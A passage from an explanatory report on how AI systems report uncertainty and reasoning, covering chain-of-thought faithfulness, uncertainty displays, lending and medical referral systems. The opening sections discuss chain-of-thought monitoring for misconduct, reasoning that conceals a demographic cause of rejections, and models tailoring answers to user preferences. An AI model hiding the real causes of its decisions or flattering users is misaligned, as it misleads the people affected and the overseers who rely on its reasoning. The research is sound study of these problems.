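If 2 of 10 responses disclose the hint, the probability that a sample includes at least one disclosure is 0.2 for one response and 0.67 for four. For hints from a professor, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 responses, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that some apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, but their measure can be high even when few responses disclose the hint. If each response independently had a 14% chance of disclosing it, the probability of at least one disclosure in 16 responses would be 91%. An applicant receives only one notice, so the rate for a single response is the relevant one for her.

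*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. Suppose a model reasons that an applicant should be refused because her debts are too high. This reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if the model needs it to reach the answer, and complete if it includes everything in the file that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava mostly check whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the hint test checks completeness, so reasoning can pass one and fail the other.

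A hiring experiment in *Thought Branches* (2025) shows how a stated reason can influence a model's decision while concealing an underlying cause. A model screened eight résumés, each in versions for Black female and White male candidates. On average, the sentences in its reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and sex on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five résumés. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified were among the strongest influences towards rejection. If such sentences appear more often for one group, they contribute to the rejection but conceal why the model judged the candidate overqualified.

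Someone monitoring a model for misconduct needs less from its chain of thought than the applicant does. As Young recounts, Baker and colleagues argued that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it does not mirror the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour the monitor is looking for. If a trace mentions a plan to falsify a document, that is a good reason to stop the process even if the trace is incomplete. A trace that mentions no such plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

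How much a monitor can learn depends partly on whether the task requires written reasoning. A model that cannot solve a problem without intermediate steps has to write some of them down. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the reasoning's causal role to the task's difficulty. When the answer is easy, the reasoning can be unnecessary. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B agreed with a suggested answer 37% of the time before it saw the suggestion and 95% of the time afterwards. With the suggestion present, most of its reasoning steps had no measurable effect on the answer. Many credit decisions may be easy in this sense, because a model can form a judgement from a few figures without writing anything.

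Reasoning length is a less reliable sign. Earlier work cited in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that longer chains were generally easier to monitor, but Anthropic's 2025 study found that unfaithful chains tended to be longer than faithful ones. Young found no consistent relationship across his 12 models.

How much the reasoning helps a monitor also depends on what else the monitor can see. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, judge whether other models had tailored their answers to a user's preference. Showing it the reasoning as well as the prompt and final answer raised its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue to the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the clue came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. The reasoning helped, but the monitors could infer most of what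 they detected from the answer itself.

The value of this evidence can change with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

For decisions about people, the reasoning is probably most useful as a source of hypotheses that the lender or employer can test. An auditor who notices "overqualified" in many rejections can rerun the same résumés under names associated with different groups and count how often the word appears for each group. If it appears more often for one group, she has evidence of a problem that no single explanation would have revealed.

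## How people respond when a system reports its uncertainty

A loan officer who sees "82% confident" beside a recommendation can accept it, check it or overrule it. The figure improves her decisions only if it leads her to accept more of the right recommendations or reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers have tested such displays mainly on members of the public recruited online, who often react to them without making better decisions.

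### Early experiments with scores and hedges

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues showed people a confidence score with each of an AI system's recommendations. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) review this work in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* and explain that decisions did not improve because people also struggled with the cases in which the system had low confidence. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could lead people to accept recommendations without improving results more than confidence scores alone did.

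Language models can also hedge in words. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident answers with hedged ones such as "I'm not sure, but...", and later papers describe their result differently. According to Poelitz and colleagues, the hedge made people accept fewer answers but did not make people more accurate. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, write that it reduced people's reliance on the model when the model was wrong. Both could be right if the hedge also made people reject correct answers, leaving them more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

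Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this rate for different opening phrases. It was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". It was 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", which many readers would take to mean much the same as "I'm pretty sure". A bank that turned percentages into phrases, as Liu and colleagues did, would have to test how its staff read each phrase.

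Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between what language models know and what people think they know. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, cites their work as evidence that models both lack some self-knowledge and fail to communicate the uncertainty they do register. If poor communication were the main problem, showing people the models' uncertainty should improve their decisions.

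### Uncertainty about an answer, a claim or a word

In an experiment published in June 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues tested how people respond when a system reports its uncertainty, and whether it helps to show where in an answer the doubt lies. The 192 participants were US adults, mostly graduates, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was right on four questions and wrong on four. Before deciding, participants could follow links in the model's answer or search the web.

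All participants saw the same answers, but the researchers divided them into four groups of 48 with different displays:

- The comparison group saw no uncertainty.
- The whole-answer group saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about its entire answer.
- The diagram group saw the main claim linked to arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty.
- The shaded-words group saw uncertain words in red, with darker shading for words that had lower token probabilities.

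| Display | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading low-probability words red raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the gains from accepting more right answers and the losses from accepting more wrong ones cancelled out. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that cues on single words reassure people. When only a few words are red, the rest of the answer may look reliable, but a false statement can go unshaded if the model gives it a high probability.

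The other two displays did not change agreement significantly, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.23 standard deviations for the whole-answer bar and 0.40 for the diagram. This is not necessarily harmful. Some people had good reason to be less sure, since people in every group rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 while getting more than a third of the questions wrong.

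The diagram also led people to check less. Those who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the comparison group, and they clicked fewer links. (The paper reports a fall in link clicks from 55.7% to 31.8% but gives much lower figures for the diagram group elsewhere, so the size of that effect is uncertain.) They were also more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside sources. This would be a problem for a bank or hospital, because people would be replacing an independent check with uncertainties that the model itself had reported.

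The diagram group searched less often than the comparison group, but its searches were better targeted. It searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong, about the same as the comparison group's rate across all questions, but on only 15.7% of those the AI got right. Many of the searches it skipped may therefore have been for answers that needed no correction. Its accuracy was also close to the comparison group's.

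None of the displays changed accuracy significantly, though the experiment was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small gain or loss. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty scores may have been too low on wrong answers, since the researchers did not select or correct the scores for accuracy. They also suggest that the questions were hard enough that checking did not always help. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling highly confident but got only half the questions right.

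Besides their level of detail, the displays also differed in their source and appearance. The shading came from token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram came from the model's statements, and all three looked quite different. The researchers argue that each level of detail needs its own method and design. Varying them together makes the comparison realistic, but it doesn't show whether people agreed more because the display marked single words, because of the shading itself, or because of the numbers behind it.

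### Hedges on the right and wrong cases

Poelitz and colleagues separated the effect of seeing a hedge from the effect of seeing it in the right place. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI system which of 24 similar pieces to place but can't see the system's board. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the system may choose the wrong one and report that it has placed the pink piece.

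In the study, 210 UK adults viewed these exchanges, took the person's role and said whether they would accept each move. The AI had chosen the right piece in 36% of the moves. Each participant saw one of five versions, which varied in the content of the AI's message or whether the board was visible.

To measure how well people told right moves from wrong ones, the researchers calculated

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

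A person who accepts everything or rejects everything has a *D* of 0. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of moves out of 100 that people would judge correctly if 36 were right and 64 wrong. Judging correctly means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

| Version | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | *D*, in points | Sound decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
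| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 | 42 |
| Precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 | 56 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 | 67 |
| Description, with hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 | 54 |
| Original message, board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 | 68 |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description of the piece helped considerably, even without any information about uncertainty, because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

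The researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. This reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 57.1% to 36.4%, a barely statistically significant difference. People then did about as well as those who could see the board. No real system could use this method, because a system that could identify its wrong moves would avoid making them.

A real system would have to hedge when its own uncertainty is high. To test this, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and added a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely across the pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. People did no better with these hedges than with the description alone, and they accepted right moves that carried a hedge 49% of the time,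 compared with 87% without the hedge.

The model's uncertainty was unusually uninformative on the moves in the experiment, with an AUROC of 0.5. Across a larger set of 554 moves it was 0.65, so hedges based on it might work better in other parts of the game. Participants also only said what they would do, and their choices did not affect the game. Even so, the experiment shows that people can benefit from hedges when they appear on the right cases.

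### When a display can help

A display can improve decisions if it separates right outputs from wrong ones and the person can do better than the system on the cases it flags. Suppose the system flags a share *q* of its cases, and a person accepts the others without review. If the system is right on a share $a_f$ of the flagged cases and the person is right on a share $h_f$ of them, then, compared with accepting everything,

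$$\text{change in accuracy} = q\,(h_f - a_f)$$

System B in the opening example was right on 80% of its cases overall but on only 57.5% of the 40% it was unsure about. If a loan officer decides those cases instead and gets 70% of them right, overall accuracy rises by 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.575), or 5 points, to 85%. If the system flagged 40% of its cases at random, it would be right on about 80% of the flagged cases, and an officer who got 70% of them right would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points.

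Good flags do not help if the officer finds the same cases hard. If she is right on only 50% of System B's doubtful cases, overall accuracy falls by 3 points. Poelitz and colleagues describe this problem in the 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The person and the system lack what researchers call complementarity, which means having different strengths, so that one can correct the other's errors.

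The formula also sets a low standard because it compares the display with accepting everything, while many officers catch some errors without help. If an officer's decisions are 85% accurate without a display, the same flags are worth having only if they raise her accuracy above 85%.

People can complement a system through extra information as well as skill. In the puzzle experiment, people improved when they could see the board or read what the system had placed. A loan officer could call an applicant about a missing document, which the model may have no way to do. If a display flags a case but gives the officer only the file the model has already read, she can improve on the model's decision only through better judgement. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly conclude that, on complex tasks, designers should combine uncertainty displays with explanations that help people understand what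 they are checking.

### Why rated trust is weak evidence

Developers often ask people which output they trust more, as this takes much less work than measuring decisions. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) reports an 84% preference, on trustworthiness and self-awareness, for a model that monitored its own reasoning. The researchers prompted the model to plan its solution, monitor each step and evaluate the result, following the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking.

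In 580 comparisons, evaluators saw two pieces of reasoning from the model Qwen3 8B without knowing which prompts had produced them. They judged the self-monitoring version more trustworthy in 84.1% of all comparisons and in 82.0% of those against ordinary chain of thought. Trustworthiness here meant avoiding confident errors and matching certainty to correctness, which is more specific than a general feeling of trust.

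Even so, the evaluators could rarely have chosen a version because only that one avoided an error. Elenjical and colleagues report error rates of 4.1% for the self-monitoring version and 7.4% for the alternatives, so at least 88% of the pairs contained no error in either version. On the complete sets of test questions, Qwen's accuracy also changed much less than one would expect from the evaluators' preference. It got 91.65% of grade-school mathematics problems right with the self-monitoring prompts and 91.72% when answering directly. On a test of correcting mistakes, it scored 82.56% with the self-monitoring prompts and 79.03% when answering directly.

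The procedure may also have favoured reasoning that mentions checking. Before choosing between two pieces of reasoning, evaluators rated each on whether it acknowledged uncertainty, diagnosed an error and tried to correct it. The prompts instructed the model to produce such text. Hiding the prompts' names did not hide that text, so evaluators may have rewarded the appearance of monitoring.

A test of appropriate reliance would measure whether the reasoning led people to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. This requires enough wrong answers, and at an error rate of 4.1%, 580 outputs would include only about 24.

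In the largest of these experiments, participants' ratings changed with a confidence label that carried no information. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 US adults one correct or incorrect chatbot answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. For most participants, they added a label indicating high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right.

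On average, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence indicators at 3.77 out of 5 and those with low-confidence indicators at 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. The incorrect medical answer gave daily doses of up to 7,400 mg, while the correct one gave up to 2,400 mg.

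The type of indicator, such as a percentage or a list of sources, explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. It had no detectable effect once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right. Trust then depended mainly on correctness, with a difference of 1.94 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. In a regulated setting, people often have to act before they learn the outcome, so the ratings participants gave before this feedback also matter, though they mostly reflect a first impression.

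Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, aged 16 to 29, about what they thought a confidence indicator meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One interviewee assumed that a highly confident system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. A trust rating would not show which meaning a person had in mind.

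A fall in trust is also hard to interpret. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reported a preregistered experiment on health information with 500 US adults. The comparison group saw only the standard disclaimer "AI can make mistakes". The others also read cards that described specific risks, with examples. Some cards presented the risks as specific to health, and some participants also read about how language models work.

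The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, or 0.45 standard deviations, and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. People were also slightly less confident about deciding when to use a language model, at 3.85 compared with 3.97, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the cards would raise confidence. Many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

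Losing some confidence may have been an improvement for the people who knew least about language models. In the comparison group, they reported the most trust and the most confidence about when to rely on the models. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone relied on the right answers, so the experiment can't show whether losing confidence helped. Their warnings were also about language models in general and did not help people identify which answers to doubt.

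Trying to maximize users' trust ratings can do harm. The APS column suggests that models express too little uncertainty partly because the people who rated their answers during training preferred confident ones. A vendor that used similar ratings to choose how its system displays confidence could also end up understating uncertainty.

### From online participants to trained staff

The two conditions for a useful display also apply to professionals, but professional knowledge may make complementarity more likely. An experienced credit analyst may notice that an unusual income pattern is normal for a fishing business, which most online participants would miss. Villavicencio and colleagues caution that uncertainty displays may affect accuracy differently when tasks match people's own expertise. But expertise does not guarantee a benefit. An applicant with a very short credit history may be hard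 for both the model and the analyst to assess, because both have little information.

Professionals also have more opportunity to learn how far they can trust a system. Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour, whereas a loan officer might use the same display for years. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's willingness to accept advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the confidence the system stated. Staff who regularly learn outcomes might therefore correct for a display whose stated confidence is too high. In lending, this would work mainly for approvals, because the officer rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

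The exact effects in these experiments are less likely to carry over to regulated settings. Shading words might not raise agreement among doctors, because they could recognize a false statement whatever its colour, and a diagram might not reduce checking where procedure requires it. But busy staff could use a high confidence score as a reason to skip a check. Experiments with clinicians provide more direct evidence about expert users, though not about loan officers.

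A lender could test an uncertainty display on its own loan officers before using it for real decisions. The officers would review past applications with known outcomes, including some with wrong recommendations, and half of them would see the display. The lender would then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong recommendations from 57% to 36%, each group would need to make about 90 independent judgements of wrong recommendations. If the system errs in 5% of cases, an ordinary sample would need about 1,800 applications per group to include that many, so deliberately adding errors would make the test much smaller. The AI Act's oversight rules require officers to be aware of automation bias, and the test would give better evidence than a trust survey that they can resist it.

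## Medicine and the referral of uncertain cases to clinicians

Some US clinics use IDx-DR, an AI system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy without a doctor. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. The system gives no result when its photographs are too poor. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that its maker now calls it LumineticsCore. It is a narrow image classifier and doesn't describe its own reasoning, but it does monitor the quality of its photographs, and a trial tested that check along with the diagnosis.

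### A device that refuses poor photographs

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. The software checked whether the pictures showed the right part of the retina and had good enough focus, colour and exposure. If the pictures failed, the operator could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. The device then reported that it had detected more than mild eye disease, that it had not, or that the images were too poor to judge.

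Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic photographs and a scan of each patient's retinas, and expert readers graded these without seeing the device's results. The device detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity), against targets of 85% and 82.5%. The specificity is adjusted because the trial recruited extra high-risk patients. The device gave a result for 96.1% of the 852 patients with a complete expert grading.

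| Device's output | Patients | Had the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 238 | 173 (73%) |
| Disease not detected | 581 | 25 (4%) |
| Images too poor | 33 | 10 (30%) |

The patients the system refused were about as likely to have the disease as everyone else in the trial, so a refusal is not a sign of disease, but it does prevent false reassurance. If a clinic refers these 33 patients to a specialist along with everyone who tests positive, specialists see 183 of the 208 people with the disease. If staff treat a refusal as an all-clear, ten of those 183 go home without a referral.

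Refusing on a tested criterion like this is much easier to validate than a stated confidence. A person can look at the same photograph and see whether it is blurred. Because the software was locked before the trial, the researchers could count how often the rule refused patients, and they also checked how many of those patients had the disease. A stated confidence has to be accurate over a range of values, and rewording the request can change it.

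When the device refuses to give a result, it also reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator can retake the picture. A confidence score of 62% doesn't show the operator what to fix. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and about 24% needed eye drops before the device could give a result.

The quality check covers only one source of error, though. All 25 missed cases and 65 false alarms came from photographs that had passed it. The maker funded the trial, although an outside contractor controlled access to the software until the data were final. Another 40 patients lacked a complete expert grading, and if the device had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

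Later devices have gone through similar trials. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study of a handheld successor at eight practices in 2023, with essentially the same quality check. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival device, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

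According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR's maker reports that over 1,000 clinics have deployed the device. The maker also accepts contractual liability for it in place of clinicians, which the review calls exceptional. A company can more easily estimate the cost of that liability when a trial has measured how often the device errs and how often it returns no result.

### Learning when to refer

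When the picture is clear but the disease is hard to recognize, a quality check doesn't help, but a hospital can use past results to learn when the AI is more likely to be right than its clinicians. Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed such a system, CoDoC, in *Nature Medicine* in July 2023.

CoDoC works alongside an existing AI model and does not need to see the images. As Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain, it learns from three facts about each past case: the model's score from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is), the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease, for instance according to a biopsy. A few hundred cases are typically enough. In simplified form, CoDoC estimates the model's advantage at each score *s*:

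$$A(s) = P(\text{model right} \mid s) - P(\text{clinician right} \mid s)$$

It accepts the model's result where the advantage is positive and passes the case to a clinician where it is negative. Here is an invented example:

| Model's score | Share of cases | Model right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 60% | 98% | 96% | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 25% | 62% | 84% | Clinician |
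| 0.8 to 1 | 15% | 93% | 88% | Model |

The model alone would be right in about 88% of cases, the clinicians alone in about 92%, and the combination in about 94%. If the clinicians were right on only 55% of the middle group, CoDoC would leave those cases to the model as well, whereas an ordinary confidence threshold would still refer them. CoDoC doesn't need the model's scores to be calibrated, because it learns from past outcomes how often the model is right at each score. This example ignores that a real screening programme would have to weigh a missed cancer more heavily than a false alarm.

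On a large set of historical UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual practice, in which two readers assess each image and a further review settles disagreements. The announcement's phrase "without missing any true positives" means that the rate of missed cancers stayed the same, not that it fell to zero. In simulations that let the AI decide some cases alone, clinicians had two-thirds fewer cases to read. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5 to 15% at the same rate of missed cases, but only for three of the five commercial AI systems in the study.

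Dvijotham and Cemgil describe this research as purely theoretical, because nobody used CoDoC to make decisions about patients. The clinicians' readings came from ordinary work, which mixed easy and difficult cases. A radiologist who receives only the difficult cases that the software refers to her may read them more carefully, or may call back more women because she expects to find disease. Either change would make the learned advantage inaccurate. An update to the AI model would also make it inaccurate, and the hospital would then have to collect new cases and retrain CoDoC.

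Results from related systems also suggest that referral can save clinicians' time. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of diagnostic uncertainty to a method that learns when to refer patients. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, their method referred 36% of patients, while the same kind of method without that measure referred 69%. Both had an F1 score of 0.96, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive results that are correct.

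*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early scarring.

A simpler form of referral is already in use. *AI Recommendations Versus Physician Decisions* (2025) studied remote medical visits in which an AI system gives the physician recommendations before a video consultation. The system withholds them when its confidence is low, meaning that it estimates an intermediate probability that the patient needs an emergency department. The physician then decides without advice that might be misleading. But this rule only detects uncertainty about whether the patient needs an emergency department. A model could be nearly certain that she doesn't and still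 be unsure whether her sore throat needs an antibiotic.

### Exam questions with no right answer

These systems work with numerical scores for a fixed set of outcomes, while a language model can produce an answer to almost any medical question, even an unanswerable one. Griot and colleagues tested models on such questions in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). According to Nazzal's *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the study found that models could do well on standard questions but fail to recognize missing answers, unanswerable questions and gaps in their own knowledge.

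Their test, MetaMedQA, has 1,373 multiple-choice questions. *Medmarks* (2026) explains that the test adds unanswerable, ambiguous and fictional questions to a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four ordinary options, plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) counts 115 questions whose correct answer is "None of the above" and 162 whose correct answer is "I don't know". A hundred of these 277 questions concern an organ that does not exist.

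The table shows how four more recent models did. GPT-4.1 nano is a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are larger ones, and Jev is a model from TypeSafe AI that outputs only probabilities for options the user has listed. The last column shows the share of the 162 unanswerable questions on which the model chose "I don't know".

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | "I don't know" when correct |
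|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.4% | 0.276 | 0.582 | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 0.062 | 0.819 | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 8.6% |
| Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 10.5% |

The results for the first two models come from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), and those for the other two from Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho. GPT-5.5 also chose "None of the above" on 67.8% of the questions where that was the correct answer, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4.1 nano. Larger models therefore do better on some of these tests, but GPT-6 Sol did surprisingly poorly on unanswerable questions, choosing "I don't know" on only 14 of 162. The other 148 make up more than 60% of its 237 errors, and it was right about 93% of the time on the rest of the test.

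The results don't yet establish that GPT-6 Sol is worse than GPT-5.5 at recognizing what it can't answer. The researchers used different prompts for the two models, and the GPT-5.5 prompt also asked whether the model needed more information, which may have made it more cautious. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each model only once and call their findings preliminary. A model could also score 100% in the last column by answering "I don't know" to everything, so a hospital would need to know how often a model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

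Referring cases to clinicians based on GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence would have missed most of its errors at an ordinary threshold. The model gave 93.2% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 180 of its 237 errors were among them. A hospital that referred every answer below 0.9 would send 93 questions to a doctor and miss those 180 errors.

Jev and GPT-6 Sol were about equally accurate when they accepted similar shares of the questions. Jev gave a probability of 0.9 or above to about half of its answers, and 93.4% of those were right. They included only 48 of its 346 errors. When GPT-6 Sol used a higher threshold to accept a similar share, it was right 94.2% of the time. Jev's better calibration and higher AUROC gave it no advantage in this comparison because it made more errors to begin with. A hospital choosing between two systems should therefore compare their error rates when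 both refer the same share of cases.

Jev also did much worse on difficult diagnoses. On 915 published cases, it was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-6 Sol, and its AUROC fell to 0.645. Its good calibration on exam questions would have been a poor guide to how it handled these cases.

### Missing and conflicting evidence

Patients' records often lack a test result or contain conflicting findings. Nazzal tested how GPT-4.1 nano handles this uncertainty on 45 invented cases that could be either Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis, and in whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete. Nazzal gave the model each case with three versions of the prompt, and its answers included a diagnosis, a stated confidence and whether more information was needed.

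The model was right in 93.5% of the trials that had a correct diagnosis. It was less confident when information was missing and more confident when the evidence was strong. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.876, much higher than the same model's 0.582 on MetaMedQA, but the task here was also much narrower, with only two possible diagnoses.

All seven errors occurred in cases that moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline, and five of them were in cases that also contained signs of depression. On those conflicting cases, the model was right in four of nine trials, but its average confidence was 73%. The nine trials used only three different cases, so the accuracy rate is very uncertain.

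The model's average confidence was almost the same, 71%, on cases that moderately favoured depression but lacked some information, and it got all of those right. A doctor who saw "about 70% confident" could not have told which kind of case she had. A threshold just above that level would refer both groups, even though only one contained errors. The AUROC is high despite this problem because it also counts the many easy cases, where the model was confident and right.

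*When Confidence Fails* (2026) found less sensitivity to missing information. It tested models on 500 medical exam questions that were made progressively more uncertain. The models became less accurate, but their confidence did not fall to match, so the number of confident errors rose substantially. Some models also continued to give confident answers when the correct option was unavailable. These results don't necessarily contradict Nazzal's, because a model may detect that a case lacks cognitive testing when prompted to assess whether it needs more information, yet fail to detect a detail missing from an exam question.

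Calibration also varies between fields of medicine. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 100 exam questions in each of 20 specialties. Averaged over the models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063). Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but ranked fifth for calibration. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance may explain some of the differences.

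Boie and colleagues suggest reporting calibration separately for each specialty, which seems sensible for a hospital that uses one model in many departments. But they overstate what the measure shows when they write that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one in ten recommendations is confidently wrong. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and gets them all right also has an ECE of 0.10.

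### When doctors themselves disagree

All these tests assume a correct answer exists, but medical guidelines sometimes conflict. A study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026 examined whether language models recommend unnecessary tests and treatments. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the models correctly advised against them in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%.

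The models did worse where medical guidance is disputed. They recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and unnecessary ultrasound scans in 42.8% of cases involving small thyroid nodules found by accident. Different chatbots also gave conflicting advice on identical cases, and their rates of unnecessary testing ranged from below 10% to 80%. The researcher Dean Ariel said the models make mistakes mainly where doctors themselves hesitate.

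The reported results cover the models' recommendations, not their confidence. But they show why a model's uncertainty and disagreement among doctors can be quite different. Suppose one model recommends an ultrasound every time a doctor asks about a small nodule, and another never does. Repeated sampling would give each model a confidence of 100%, and neither would refer the case. Someone would find the disagreement only by comparing the two models or looking up the guidelines.

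Disputed guidance also makes calibration hard to define. If a model recommends ultrasound for 100 nodules with 90% confidence, and the answer key follows a guideline that advises against it, every answer is marked wrong and the ECE is 0.9. If the key instead follows a guideline that recommends ultrasound, every answer is marked right and the ECE is 0.1. This could partly explain the poor calibration that Boie and colleagues found in social and preventive medicine, for which they mention ambiguous answers as a possible cause.

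Referral also works less well when the uncertainty comes from disagreement between guidelines. A clinician can resolve uncertainty about the facts if she knows more than the model or can order another test, but she can't settle a dispute between guidelines by examining the patient more carefully. The system would be more useful if it reported that the guidelines differ and explained why, so that she could follow her hospital's policy and discuss the choice with the patient. A single percentage would combine this disagreement with uncertainty about the facts, and the clinician would not know which to act on.

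### Doctors working with a model that explains its doubts

Most of the experiments on uncertainty displays used members of the public, who often responded to the display without making better decisions. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested ConfiDx with medical experts. ConfiDx is a language model trained to diagnose a case, recognize when the evidence leaves the diagnosis uncertain, and explain both the diagnosis and the uncertainty. The experts assessed 200 cases with or without its help.

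The experts did better than the model working alone on all four parts of the task. The model's help did not substantially improve their diagnoses, but they became 10.7% better at recognizing uncertainty and 26.3% better at explaining it. Their diagnostic explanations also became 14.6% more accurate. So a system can help doctors notice and describe doubt without making them much more likely to reach the right diagnosis.

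The cases where the model and the experts disagreed help explain this. The experts' initial diagnoses were right in 162 cases and wrong in 38.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed | 148 | 10 |
| Model disagreed | 14 | 28 |

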